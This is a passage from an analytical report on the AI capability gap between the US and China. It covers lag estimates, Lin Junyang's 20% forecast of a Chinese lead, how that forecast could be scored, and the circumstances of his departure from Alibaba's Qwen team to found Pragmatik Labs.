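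The dispute is about labs distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion can be enough to distil R1. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot have also relied on GPT-6 Astra.

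If the accusations are right, the training estimates make Chinese methods look better than they are, because some of the compute behind the Chinese models was American. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but probably cannot close it. A lab still has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and American companies can withhold their strongest models.

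Distillation is also much better for following than for leading. A lab that depends on a competitor's answers has to wait for the competitor to build a better model. It could use the compute it saves to try something new, but then it would need its own discovery to get ahead.

### Liang Wenfeng's one-twentieth

In 2026, a Chinese record of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a group of investors circulated online. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. According to the record, Liang said DeepSeek was one to two years behind the United States with one-twentieth of the compute. He hoped to cut the lag to three to six months with a larger fraction of the American compute. He thought DeepSeek could overtake American labs in a few chosen areas, but not across the board while the compute gap is an order of magnitude.

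Liang's figure of one-twentieth probably refers to the compute used to train individual models rather than a company's total. According to the record, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them newly arrived, which would be less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Liang guesses that the largest American models activate about 800 billion parameters. Trained on the same number of tokens, such a model would take 16 times as much compute as V4-Pro, which is close to his ratio of 20.

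Part of the saving comes from being late. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a lab two years behind would need only a ninth of the leader's original compute, even if it invented nothing. DeepSeek's own ingenuity would then account for a factor of about two, or nearly seven if the delay were one year. Liang's estimate is too rough to show which figure is closer.

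Liang's comments also complicate Lin's idea that poverty forces labs to be efficient. Liang says other Chinese companies, large and small, are much less interested in low costs because cheap models bring in less revenue. He attributes DeepSeek's efforts to lower costs partly to employees who want ordinary people to be able to afford its models. If he is right, labs still have to choose to pursue efficiency, even though scarcity makes it more valuable.

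### Reluctance to take risky bets

Yao and Lin both thought that Chinese caution was holding back innovation, and the history of AI partly supports them. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute, and reasoning models. But these companies also had far more compute than most of their competitors, so it is unclear whether they made these advances because they were bolder or because they had more resources.

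A shortage of chips can itself make researchers cautious. Suppose a full-scale test of a new design has a one-in-five chance of working and uses 10,000 chips for three months. A lab with 100,000 chips can try it and still train its next model in the usual way. A lab with 10,000 would probably end up with nothing to release.

Epoch AI also makes the opposite argument. A failed run costs a large lab much more than a small one, so the large lab may stick to proven methods while smaller labs try riskier ones that could save a lot of compute. Moonshot took such a risk when it replaced full attention in three-quarters of K3's layers. It reduced the risk by first trying the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, about one fifty-eighth of K3's size.

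National culture is also a rather crude explanation. Yao himself told the panel that research cultures might differ more among American labs than between American and Chinese ones. He criticised the attention Chinese labs pay to benchmark rankings, but praised DeepSeek for caring more about what was right and what worked well in practice. According to the unconfirmed record, Liang wants DeepSeek employees to spend no more than half their time on assigned projects, so they can explore their own ideas in the rest.

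Yao thought too few Chinese researchers would risk working on problems such as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after training ends. In the record, Liang calls it the next major obstacle and compares the search for a solution to drawing lots. He says the search needs ideas more than chips, and that nobody has yet found a method that works well. A Chinese lab therefore has a better chance of being the first to find one than of being the first to train the largest model.

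## What the 20% forecast means and how it stands

Lin gave a 20% chance that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. His forecast covers January 2029 to January 2031, so events in 2026 could not prove it right or wrong. By most estimates from that year, the best Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best American ones, but a company can stay three months behind its competitors for years without overtaking them.

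### What would count as leading

Neither Li nor Lin said how to judge which company is the most advanced. Alibaba would already qualify by downloads. A Chinese company also came close in October 2026 on overall benchmark scores, which measure how AI models do on standard sets of questions and tasks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's new model 55 points on its index. By that measure, Moonshot ranked second among the world's AI companies, behind Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

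Four more points would have put Moonshot first, though probably not for long. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous Fable model scored 166, according to an October issue of the same newsletter by Mantell and Stewart (2026).

The probability depends heavily on whether such a short lead counts. If a Chinese company had a 2% chance of leading in any given month, independently of the other months, its chance of leading in at least one of the 24 months Lin was asked about would be 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. In reality, a company that leads in March will often still lead in April, so the difference between the monthly and 24-month probabilities would be smaller.

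A company may also have an unreleased model that is much better than the one it sells, and outsiders cannot test it. Counting such models probably lowers the chance of a Chinese lead, since a company with plenty of chips and money can keep its best model for its own researchers, while a smaller competitor needs to sell what it has.

The 20% forecast looks too low if a Chinese company only has to rank first on any respected index for a single day, but generous if it has to lead in most areas for a year, with unreleased models included.

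### How far behind Chinese models have been

Researchers usually express the capability lag as the time between American models reaching a certain level and Chinese models reaching it.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American models led the index throughout, and the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

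Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the US-China gap at 2.7%, with the best American model ahead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) describes the gap as largely closed. But this percentage is hard to interpret. Stanford's 2025 edition compared the two countries using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers and their choices give each model a chess-style rating. If the 2026 figure uses similar ratings, with the best models at about 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing how often people prefer either model.

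The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found a much larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the method finds the values that best fit the results under this rule:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

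The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises. CAISI scaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 12.5 to 1, or a 93% success rate. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

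DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of mathematics competition problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, and 90% on a well-known science test, compared with 96%. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, and 46% to 79% on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles.

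CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, and outsiders cannot rerun its secret tests. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test to check its setup of the model. *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong using 17 benchmarks, also found a difference between public and private tests, with open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

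Developers can train a model for a public test, or do so by accident when the questions appear in its training text. So private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

Cybersecurity has its own estimates because governments worry about models that can break into computer systems. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, which scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

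Chinese models are not always weaker in cybersecurity than in other areas. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to an American model from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to a newer one from February 2026.

The shortest recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is 93 days, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Using a version of Artificial Analysis's index designed for comparisons over time, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December 2026. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

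Epoch AI also compared open and closed models in 2026 and found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. There are exceptions, such as Qwen4-Max, which is Chinese but closed, and Amazon's Ergo, which is American but open. Ergo was 177 days behind by Raschka's method, so Chinese companies were well ahead among open models.

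| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Two Chinese models, cybersecurity | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
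| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 2026 | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The lag depends a good deal on the date as well as the choice of tests, because it grows by one day every day until a new Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. It was only 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could already use it through Moonshot's service.

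Opinion in China rose and fell with these releases. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the news site iFeng, describes two months in which Chinese companies released no major flagship model and people began asking whether they were finished. K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's index from 12 points to three. An estimate made the day before its release would have looked very different from one made the day after.

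Researchers also measure the gap from different starting dates. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 110 in April, and a Chinese model reaches 100 in June. Raschka would count from January, when an American model first reached 100, and get five months. Epoch AI would count from April, when an American model first exceeded 100, and get two months.

Finally, the lag in months can shrink because American models are improving faster, even if Chinese models are no closer in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In early 2026, the four-month lag equaled eight points on the index, or two points a month. At half that pace, the same eight points would have been an eight-month lag.

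### Why a short lag need not end in a lead

If an American company releases a better model every three months and a Chinese company matches each one three months later, the lag never exceeds six months and the Chinese company never leads. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

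Following is also easier than leading, because a lab can skip experiments that its competitors have already done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Following quickly explains why the lag is short, but a company cannot overtake a competitor just by learning from it.

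佘 argues that K3.1 Pro shows Chinese progress does not depend on distillation, since Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against it. This is only moderate evidence, because Moonshot could have collected answers from Anthropic's model before then, or from another company's model.

A competitor is more likely to take the lead if its lag is short. If the best American labs stopped improving, a competitor three months behind might pass them within the year, while one 14 months behind probably would not. But the length of the lag is little help in estimating how likely those labs are to stop improving.

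### Routes to a Chinese lead

One way a Chinese lab could move ahead with fewer chips than its competitors is to find a new paradigm, for example by solving continual learning.

American labs could copy a discovery published by a Chinese lab, so the Chinese lab's lead might last only a few months. Keeping the method secret would extend the lead, but the lab would have to give up the openness that has brought Chinese models so many users.

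It is also unclear how many Chinese labs could make such a discovery. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports, citing people in the industry, that DeepSeek supplies a strong open base model and other Chinese labs close the remaining gap with further training. If so, the chance of a new paradigm from China depends largely on DeepSeek. That account seems too narrow for late 2026, when Moonshot had its own architecture and the leading Chinese model.

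American companies might also slow down because of new laws, a shortage of money or an agreement among themselves. They would have to make no progress for at least three months to lose a three-month lead, and probably longer, because Chinese labs would soon have less to copy. There was little sign of a slowdown in 2026. 佘 notes that the three leading American companies made a show of supporting calls to slow frontier AI, yet all three released major models in September or October.

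The remaining route is a sudden change in the chip supply. The United States could drop its export controls, or Chinese factories could solve their problems with memory and lithography sooner than expected. A war or blockade that closed Taiwan's factories would cut off nearly all new American AI chips. Even then, American companies would keep their existing chips, which provide about seven times as much compute as there is in China, so it could take years for a Chinese company to move ahead.

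A person could doubt every particular route to a Chinese lead and still agree with Lin's 20% figure. For example, if there were three independent routes with a 7% chance each, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. Lin did not calculate his figure this way.

### If AI does more of the research

AI systems already help build their successors, and this probably favours whoever has more compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI said the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Frontier companies could run more copies of the best models on their own research, so the gap in ability might widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

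A lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality. It can also test more of their ideas, since an AI system that proposes a hundred experiments in an hour still needs chips to run them. Most of the advantage goes to the larger lab, though it will not make progress ten times as fast, because many of the researchers will have similar ideas and a large training run still takes months.

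The lag in months can grow much less than the gap in capability, so tracking only the lag can miss most of the change. In a made-up example, two labs each improve by one point a month, and the leader is four points, or four months, ahead. AI research then raises the leader's pace to two points a month and the follower's to one and a half. A year later the leader has gained 24 points and the follower 18, so the gap has grown from four points to ten. But the leader passed the follower's current level only five months earlier, so the lag has grown by just one month.

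Two things could limit the leader's advantage. Chinese labs can use American models for their own research as long as American companies sell them access, and they soon have models that are nearly as good. Discoveries also spread when researchers change jobs or publish. Both would matter less if American companies began keeping their strongest models to themselves.

There are hints that progress is accelerating. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One such result could have many causes, and it does not show that AI researchers were responsible. Still, the period Lin was asked about begins in 2029, and AI should be doing much more of the work by then, which is one of the best reasons to put the probability below 20%.

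### Other forecasts

Few others have given a probability for the event Lin was asked about. Most have predicted the size of the gap or said in general terms who will win.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the boldest prediction when he told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. He soon softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Huang wanted to sell chips in China and had long argued against export controls, so he had a reason to describe them as failing. In contrast, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has the leading Chinese lab staying behind the leading American one even after stealing its model, mainly for lack of compute.

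In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand. It was much less sure about the longer run, when Chinese factories are more likely to catch up. Its more confident forecast barely overlaps with Lin's, since it ends between April 2028 and April 2029, about when the period Lin described begins.

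Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate is at the lower end of that range, and AISI's estimate is partly below it. Amodei has long supported export controls, so his incentives were roughly the opposite of Huang's.

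Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks after Amodei spoke. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". On Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days, or nearly 14 weeks, behind at release, and its successor was just over nine weeks behind. The gap did narrow, but it remained larger than the analysts had suggested.

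Lambert was more cautious in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He thought the claim that China would "assuredly" catch up had spread because it was simple. He thought the long-term outcome depended more on economics than on ability, and he expected closed labs to gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users.

Most of these forecasts are compatible with Lin's because they concern the size of the gap. Only Huang and Yao, whose forecast on the panel was "quite high", clearly expected more of China than Lin did.

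### Scoring and updating the forecast

Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Lin's 20% forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04 if no Chinese company leads in the period and 0.8² = 0.64 if one does. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

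One result is not enough to judge whether 20% was the right number. If no Chinese company led, someone who had said 5% would score 0.0025, much better than Lin, even if the chance really had been one in five. Testing whether Lin's probabilities are reliable would take many forecasts, to see whether the events he called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time. Yao's forecast cannot be scored because he gave no number.

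Anyone can revise the forecast before 2029 as evidence comes in. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear when a Chinese company is going to lead as when none is, it doubles the odds to 2 to 4, and the probability becomes 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or about 33%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would bring it back to 20%.

Some evidence from 2026 raises the probability and some lowers it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to first place than a sceptic would have expected in January. But a sceptic who believed that Chinese labs follow quickly and rarely lead would have expected short lags anyway, so the model's success should raise the probability by less than it does in the illustration. The growing American share of new compute, the November rule on foreign data centres and the prospect of AI-accelerated research should lower it, and they bear more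 directly on who will lead in 2029.

The historical record is too short to give a precise estimate. American models led Epoch AI's index throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, and they held its top places in the autumn of 2026. If 2026 counts as a fourth year without a Chinese lead, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from a few past cases, gives a 29% chance of a Chinese lead at some point in a two-year period. The formula doesn't account for chips or export controls, and it counts even a brief lead, so 20% or a little less was still a reasonable estimate in December 2026.

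## Whether the remarks explain Lin's departure from Alibaba

The January remarks were probably not why Lin left Alibaba. He resigned less than eight weeks after making them, and some news reports mentioned the two together, but none offered evidence that the remarks led to the resignation. The best-supported explanation is that Alibaba was about to break up his team. The shortage of compute he had described in January may also have made him more willing to leave.

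### The resignation

On the evening of 2 March 2026, Lin's team released four small models in its Qwen3.5 series, and Elon Musk praised them on X. Lin submitted his resignation the next day, according to the Chinese news outlets 36Kr and LatePost. Cheng's article is an English version of 36Kr's report, and TechNode summarises LatePost's. Lin announced his decision on X at 00:11 Beijing time on 4 March: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

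Several colleagues left around the same time. Yu Bowen, who headed post-training (the work that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant), resigned the same day, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) quotes a longer list from 36Kr, which includes Li Kaixin, a core contributor to Qwen3.5; Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models; and many younger researchers. But Hui had already gone to Meta in January, according to *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026), so he did not leave in response to Lin's resignation.

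Tongyi Lab held an emergency staff meeting on 4 March, at around noon according to Cheng or about 1 p.m. according to Willison's translation. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, answered questions alongside Zhou Jingren and Jiang Fang, the chief people officer. At about 2 p.m. Lin told his colleagues on WeChat to carry on as planned, but didn't say whether he might come back. Alibaba's shares fell as much as 4.5% in Hong Kong that day.

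Wu confirmed the departure in a letter to staff on 5 March. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) reports that he promised more resources for AI and set up a task force to speed up work on Alibaba's main models. Its members were Wu himself, Zhou Jingren and Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer. Business Chief's *Inside Alibaba's CEO-Led AI Task Force Initiative* describes the task force as a long-term change rather than an emergency response, but Wu announced it one day after Lin's post. The reports on the letter do not give an amount of money or a number of chips.

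### How reporters connected the two events

On 6 March, Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) reported that Lin's departure "followed" his January remarks. The order of events is correct, but "followed" does not mean that the remarks caused his departure. A reader could easily take it as an explanation, because the article is about the obstacles facing Chinese AI companies and immediately turns to a fall in Baidu's profit.

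Semafor also quoted Lin as saying that Chinese firms were "stretched thin just meeting delivery demands". Bloomberg's version, which NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down* reprints, is "we are stretched thin - just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". There, "stretched thin" ends one clause and "just meeting delivery demands" starts the next. Semafor dropped the dash and the rest of the second clause, which made delivery the reason the firms were stretched.

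Semafor's wording leaves out Lin's separate point about the two countries' total compute and keeps only the trouble with delivery. That sounds more like a complaint about an employer than a comparison of two countries, which makes the resignation look like a natural next step.

The NDTV headline identifies Lin by his warning, as though it were the most relevant fact about him. NDTV probably wrote the headline, since it says its staff did not edit the Bloomberg story "except for the headline". Bloomberg's text is more careful, describing the reasons for Lin's exit as unclear and introducing the January remarks as coming from one of his last public appearances as head of Qwen.

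Alibaba could have pushed Lin out for his remarks, or he could have left because of the conditions he described in them. The evidence for the first explanation is much weaker.

### Whether Alibaba punished him for speaking

Alibaba had a possible motive for wanting Lin to leave. It had pledged more than $53 billion for AI and infrastructure, and Lin, a senior employee, had told a public audience that delivery left little compute for research. He had also called the question dangerous.

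But Lin went on leading Qwen for 53 days after the panel. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, visited the Qwen office two weeks before Lin's team released the first Qwen3.5 models on 17 February. Caixin reported that Lin was still posting recruitment messages in late February. He is unlikely to have been recruiting if he had known since January that he was leaving, so whatever led him to resign probably happened in the last few days before his resignation.

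Other Chinese executives have been just as frank. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang put China six to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power rather than talent. Tencent's president and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu, have also spoken publicly about the shortage. These men run their companies, so they had less to fear than Lin did. Still, if Wu can discuss the shortage in public, the subject was probably not forbidden at Alibaba.

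### The plan to break up his team

Days before Lin resigned, Alibaba began reorganising its AI work again. Qwen had its own teams for pretraining, post-training and infrastructure (the software and machines that run training across thousands of chips). According to Cheng, Tongyi Lab planned to split Qwen into units for pretraining, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and to merge these with other teams in the lab, including those behind the Wan and Bailing models.

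Lin had instead been pushing since 2025 to bring together the people working on language, images, video and code, so that they could train models more efficiently. The Qwen team had once proposed merging with the Wan team, but the proposal failed, and Qwen built its own image model. Alibaba's plan would also have joined Qwen to Wan, but it would have dissolved Lin's team, which his own plan would have enlarged.

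Caixin reports two related disagreements. Lin wanted pretraining and post-training to stay together, while other Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, were separating them. He also wanted Qwen to have more control over its own infrastructure.

Single teams and shared departments both have advantages. If a finished model keeps making mistakes with a certain programming language, the cause may be a shortage of examples in the pretraining data, and one team can trace and fix the fault more quickly than two departments with separate managers. But if a company has several model teams, each may write similar training software, and a shared department would avoid the duplication.

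The reorganisation also brought in a possible successor. Zhou Hao had spent about four years at Google DeepMind and had worked on Gemini 3.0. He joined Alibaba in January and reported directly to Zhou Jingren, Lin's manager. According to a rumour, Zhou Hao would take over Lin's whole team. 36Kr learned that his role was still under discussion, and many employees expected him to lead only post-training. On the day of the announcement, Willison suspected that Zhou Hao's appointment had triggered the resignation, but said he had not confirmed this.

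At the staff meeting, executives described the changes as an expansion and denied that internal politics were involved. Jiang admitted that the company had not communicated well enough with staff.

The lab's reorganisation is the explanation with the most support. LatePost, 36Kr and Caixin all connect Lin's departure with changes in the lab, the timing fits, and Alibaba does not dispute that it was reorganising. But the details come from unnamed sources, and none of the reports quotes Lin giving the reorganisation as his reason.

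Lin's departure seems mostly unrelated to his January argument, since a company with plenty of chips can also break up a team against its leader's wishes. The disagreement over infrastructure is the most closely related part, because the close fit between algorithms and machines that Lin had described to the panel is harder to achieve when the engineers who run the machines work for another department.

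### Competition with Steven Hoi's team

Lu's source, an unnamed insider, gives a different explanation. Some large Chinese internet companies use a "racehorse" system, in which several teams try different approaches to the same important project. The insider told Lu that Lin had been competing in this way with Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who joined Alibaba in February 2025. Hoi moved to Tongyi Lab that September to work on models that combine text with images and sound. He also reported to Zhou Jingren.

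By the insider's own account, however, Lin was ahead. Hoi's results were reportedly disappointing, while Lin's team had just delivered Qwen3.5. This makes their rivalry a less obvious reason for Lin to resign. The explanation makes more sense if Lin was tired of competing, because the insider expected him to face Zhou Hao next, so outperforming Hoi would not have ended the competition.

Internal races are a matter of management rather than of the gap between China and the United States, but they could make a shortage of compute worse. If two teams each train a model for the same purpose and the company keeps only one, much of the compute used on the other served only to provide a backup. An American company with ten times as many chips could spare that compute more easily. Lu's source did not make this argument, though, and the whole account comes from that one person.

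### Too little compute for Alibaba's own researchers

The staff meeting provides the strongest link to the January remarks. Employees asked why outside customers, including startups, could easily buy compute from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own teams were short of compute and staff. Zhou Jingren replied that the model team had long worked with limited resources. He attributed the difference between internal and external access to "several historical factors" and said the company was working on a broader plan, but gave no details.

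This exchange is good evidence that Lin described Alibaba accurately in January. Zhou acknowledged that researchers were short of chips while customers were not, and he had little reason to admit this to an angry audience unless it was true. Other Qwen employees had earlier told 36Kr that limited compute and infrastructure were slowing work on new models.

The employees' accounts of the shortage are less useful for explaining why Lin left. They describe the employees' own frustrations, and the reports do not say that Lin shared them or resigned over them. The shortage had also lasted for years, so it cannot by itself explain why he resigned on 3 March. It was probably a long-standing grievance that made the reorganisation harder to accept.

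Customer demand for Alibaba's inference compute had probably increased since the panel. In January, Alibaba connected its shopping and travel services to the Qwen app, and for the Lunar New Year it launched a promotion worth 3 billion yuan, about $435 million. Li (2026) reports in *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* that the app reached 73.5 million users in a day over the holiday, about half as many as ByteDance's Doubao. Those users need inference compute, as cloud customers do. It is unknown how much of that compute would otherwise have gone to Lin's team.

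Alibaba had commercial reasons to want more from Qwen. Lu points out that, despite their many downloads, the models were not among the five most used in one week of February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba Cloud had 27% of China's market for AI cloud services, compared with 49% for ByteDance's Volcano Engine.

Some people therefore suspected that Alibaba had driven staff out by giving the model team commercial targets. If so, the departure would fit the January argument well, because researchers would have been working for delivery even when they had chips. Alibaba told China Daily that it had never judged the team by commercial measures such as daily users. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but no named person has contradicted its denial. The denial covers only how Alibaba assessed the team,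 not how it divided the chips. Caixin does report a wider shift at Alibaba Cloud towards products for particular industries, which sometimes conflicts with basic research.

### Whether he chose to leave

Taibo's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026) reports that Chen Cheng, a contributor to Qwen, was heartbroken and believed that leaving was not Lin's choice. Chen had worked with Lin on the small-model release only two days earlier, so he was better placed to know than an outside commentator. In Taibo's account, however, he did not explain what he meant.

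In response to similar rumours, 36Kr pointed out that Lin had submitted a resignation. This is weak evidence that he left willingly, because people often resign when an employer takes away the job they want. If Alibaba was going to split Qwen among several managers, Lin could have resigned because he felt he had no real choice. He also seems to have announced his decision before settling the terms. 36Kr reported that he had not finalised the details with Alibaba by 4 March, although Caixin reported that he completed the formalities on 3 March. His last day was 7 March.

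Lin does not appear to have publicly given a reason for leaving. His post on X contained only the announcement, and neither he nor Alibaba answered Bloomberg's questions that day. Reporters described his later WeChat messages as emotional but found no explanation in them.

### Qwen without Lin

One investor told 36Kr that if the whole group left, Qwen could fall six months to a year behind while Alibaba rebuilt the team. That delay does not seem to have happened. Nusca (2026) reports in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?* that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max by the beginning of August, two months after its previous flagship, Qwen3.7. Alibaba said the new model slightly outperformed Kimi K3 on key benchmarks. Qwen4-Max followed in November.

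Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on as many tokens as the largest original open Qwen3 model, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than four times as many as that model's training. The team evidently had a lot of compute for at least one large run. Alibaba has not published the figures needed to compare this run with the training of Qwen3-Max, a model of more than a trillion parameters that Lin's team built in 2025.

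The summer's releases are better evidence that Qwen did not depend on Lin than that Alibaba changed how it divided its compute after he left. Alibaba had been expanding its computing capacity since before he resigned, and some of the work on those models probably began under him. The promised resources may still have helped ease the shortage, and so may the decision later in March to put Tongyi Lab and four other units under Wu's direct control. By November, Alibaba was using its own chips to train its next Qwen model, according to a headline in TechNode's news feed.

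They are also weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute forced Lin out. If the team could train a model of this size within five months of his departure, its position in March was probably not hopeless. However, Lin could not have known what Alibaba would do after he left.

### Pragmatik Labs

Lin announced his own company, Pragmatik Labs, in August 2026. It is based in Shanghai and develops AI agents for office tasks done on a computer and physical tasks done by machines. The name comes from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. Dina (2026), in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, quotes Lin's explanation: "The name just means being back to where it happens."

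Lin raised money quickly. 凤凰网's *林俊旸官宣Pragmatik Labs* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's launch, reports that he was already seeking several hundred million dollars in May. In June, unnamed sources told reporters that the investment firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG had each put in $100 million and Tencent $20 million. Investors valued the company at about $2 billion, though it had no product or revenue.

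By 20 November Pragmatik's valuation had reached $5 billion, but the new round raised only tens of millions of dollars, so the new investors bought at most about 2% of the company. The valuation reflects their hopes for Lin more than anything Pragmatik has built.

One of the early investors was a 10-billion-yuan fund wholly owned by the Shanghai government. A city government would have been an unlikely backer if Lin's remarks had made him politically unwelcome. Tencent, whose own senior scientist spoke on the same panel, invested anyway. These investments are further evidence against the idea that Lin lost his job for speaking out, although they don't show how Alibaba's managers felt in January.

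Starting a company would not get Lin more chips, but it could let him use a larger share of them for research. Pragmatik's $220 million would buy 5,500 of Nvidia's B300s at about $40,000 each, if it spent all its money on them and US rules allowed the sale. Alibaba has far more compute than that, but a new company has few customers to serve. If the Qwen team could use only 20% of its compute for research, a startup with a quarter as much compute could do more research by using all of it. Lin may have had this in mind, but he could equally have wanted his own company or needed a new job.

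凤凰网 argues that Lin is not trying to build another large-model company. In its interpretation, he expects language models to become a commodity and thinks the advantage will go to whoever can make them do real work. This resembles his January remark that he could accept not having the world's best model if his models were useful. The plan would also make sense for someone who doubted that a Chinese lab could win by scale.

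The choice is weak evidence of what Lin now thinks about that contest, because he set up a robotics team at Alibaba in 2025, before he gave his forecast. He does not discuss compute or the US-China gap in the coverage of Pragmatik's launch and its November funding. He does not appear to have publicly revised the 20% figure, so the January panel remains the best record of his view.

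## What Baidu's profit fall shows

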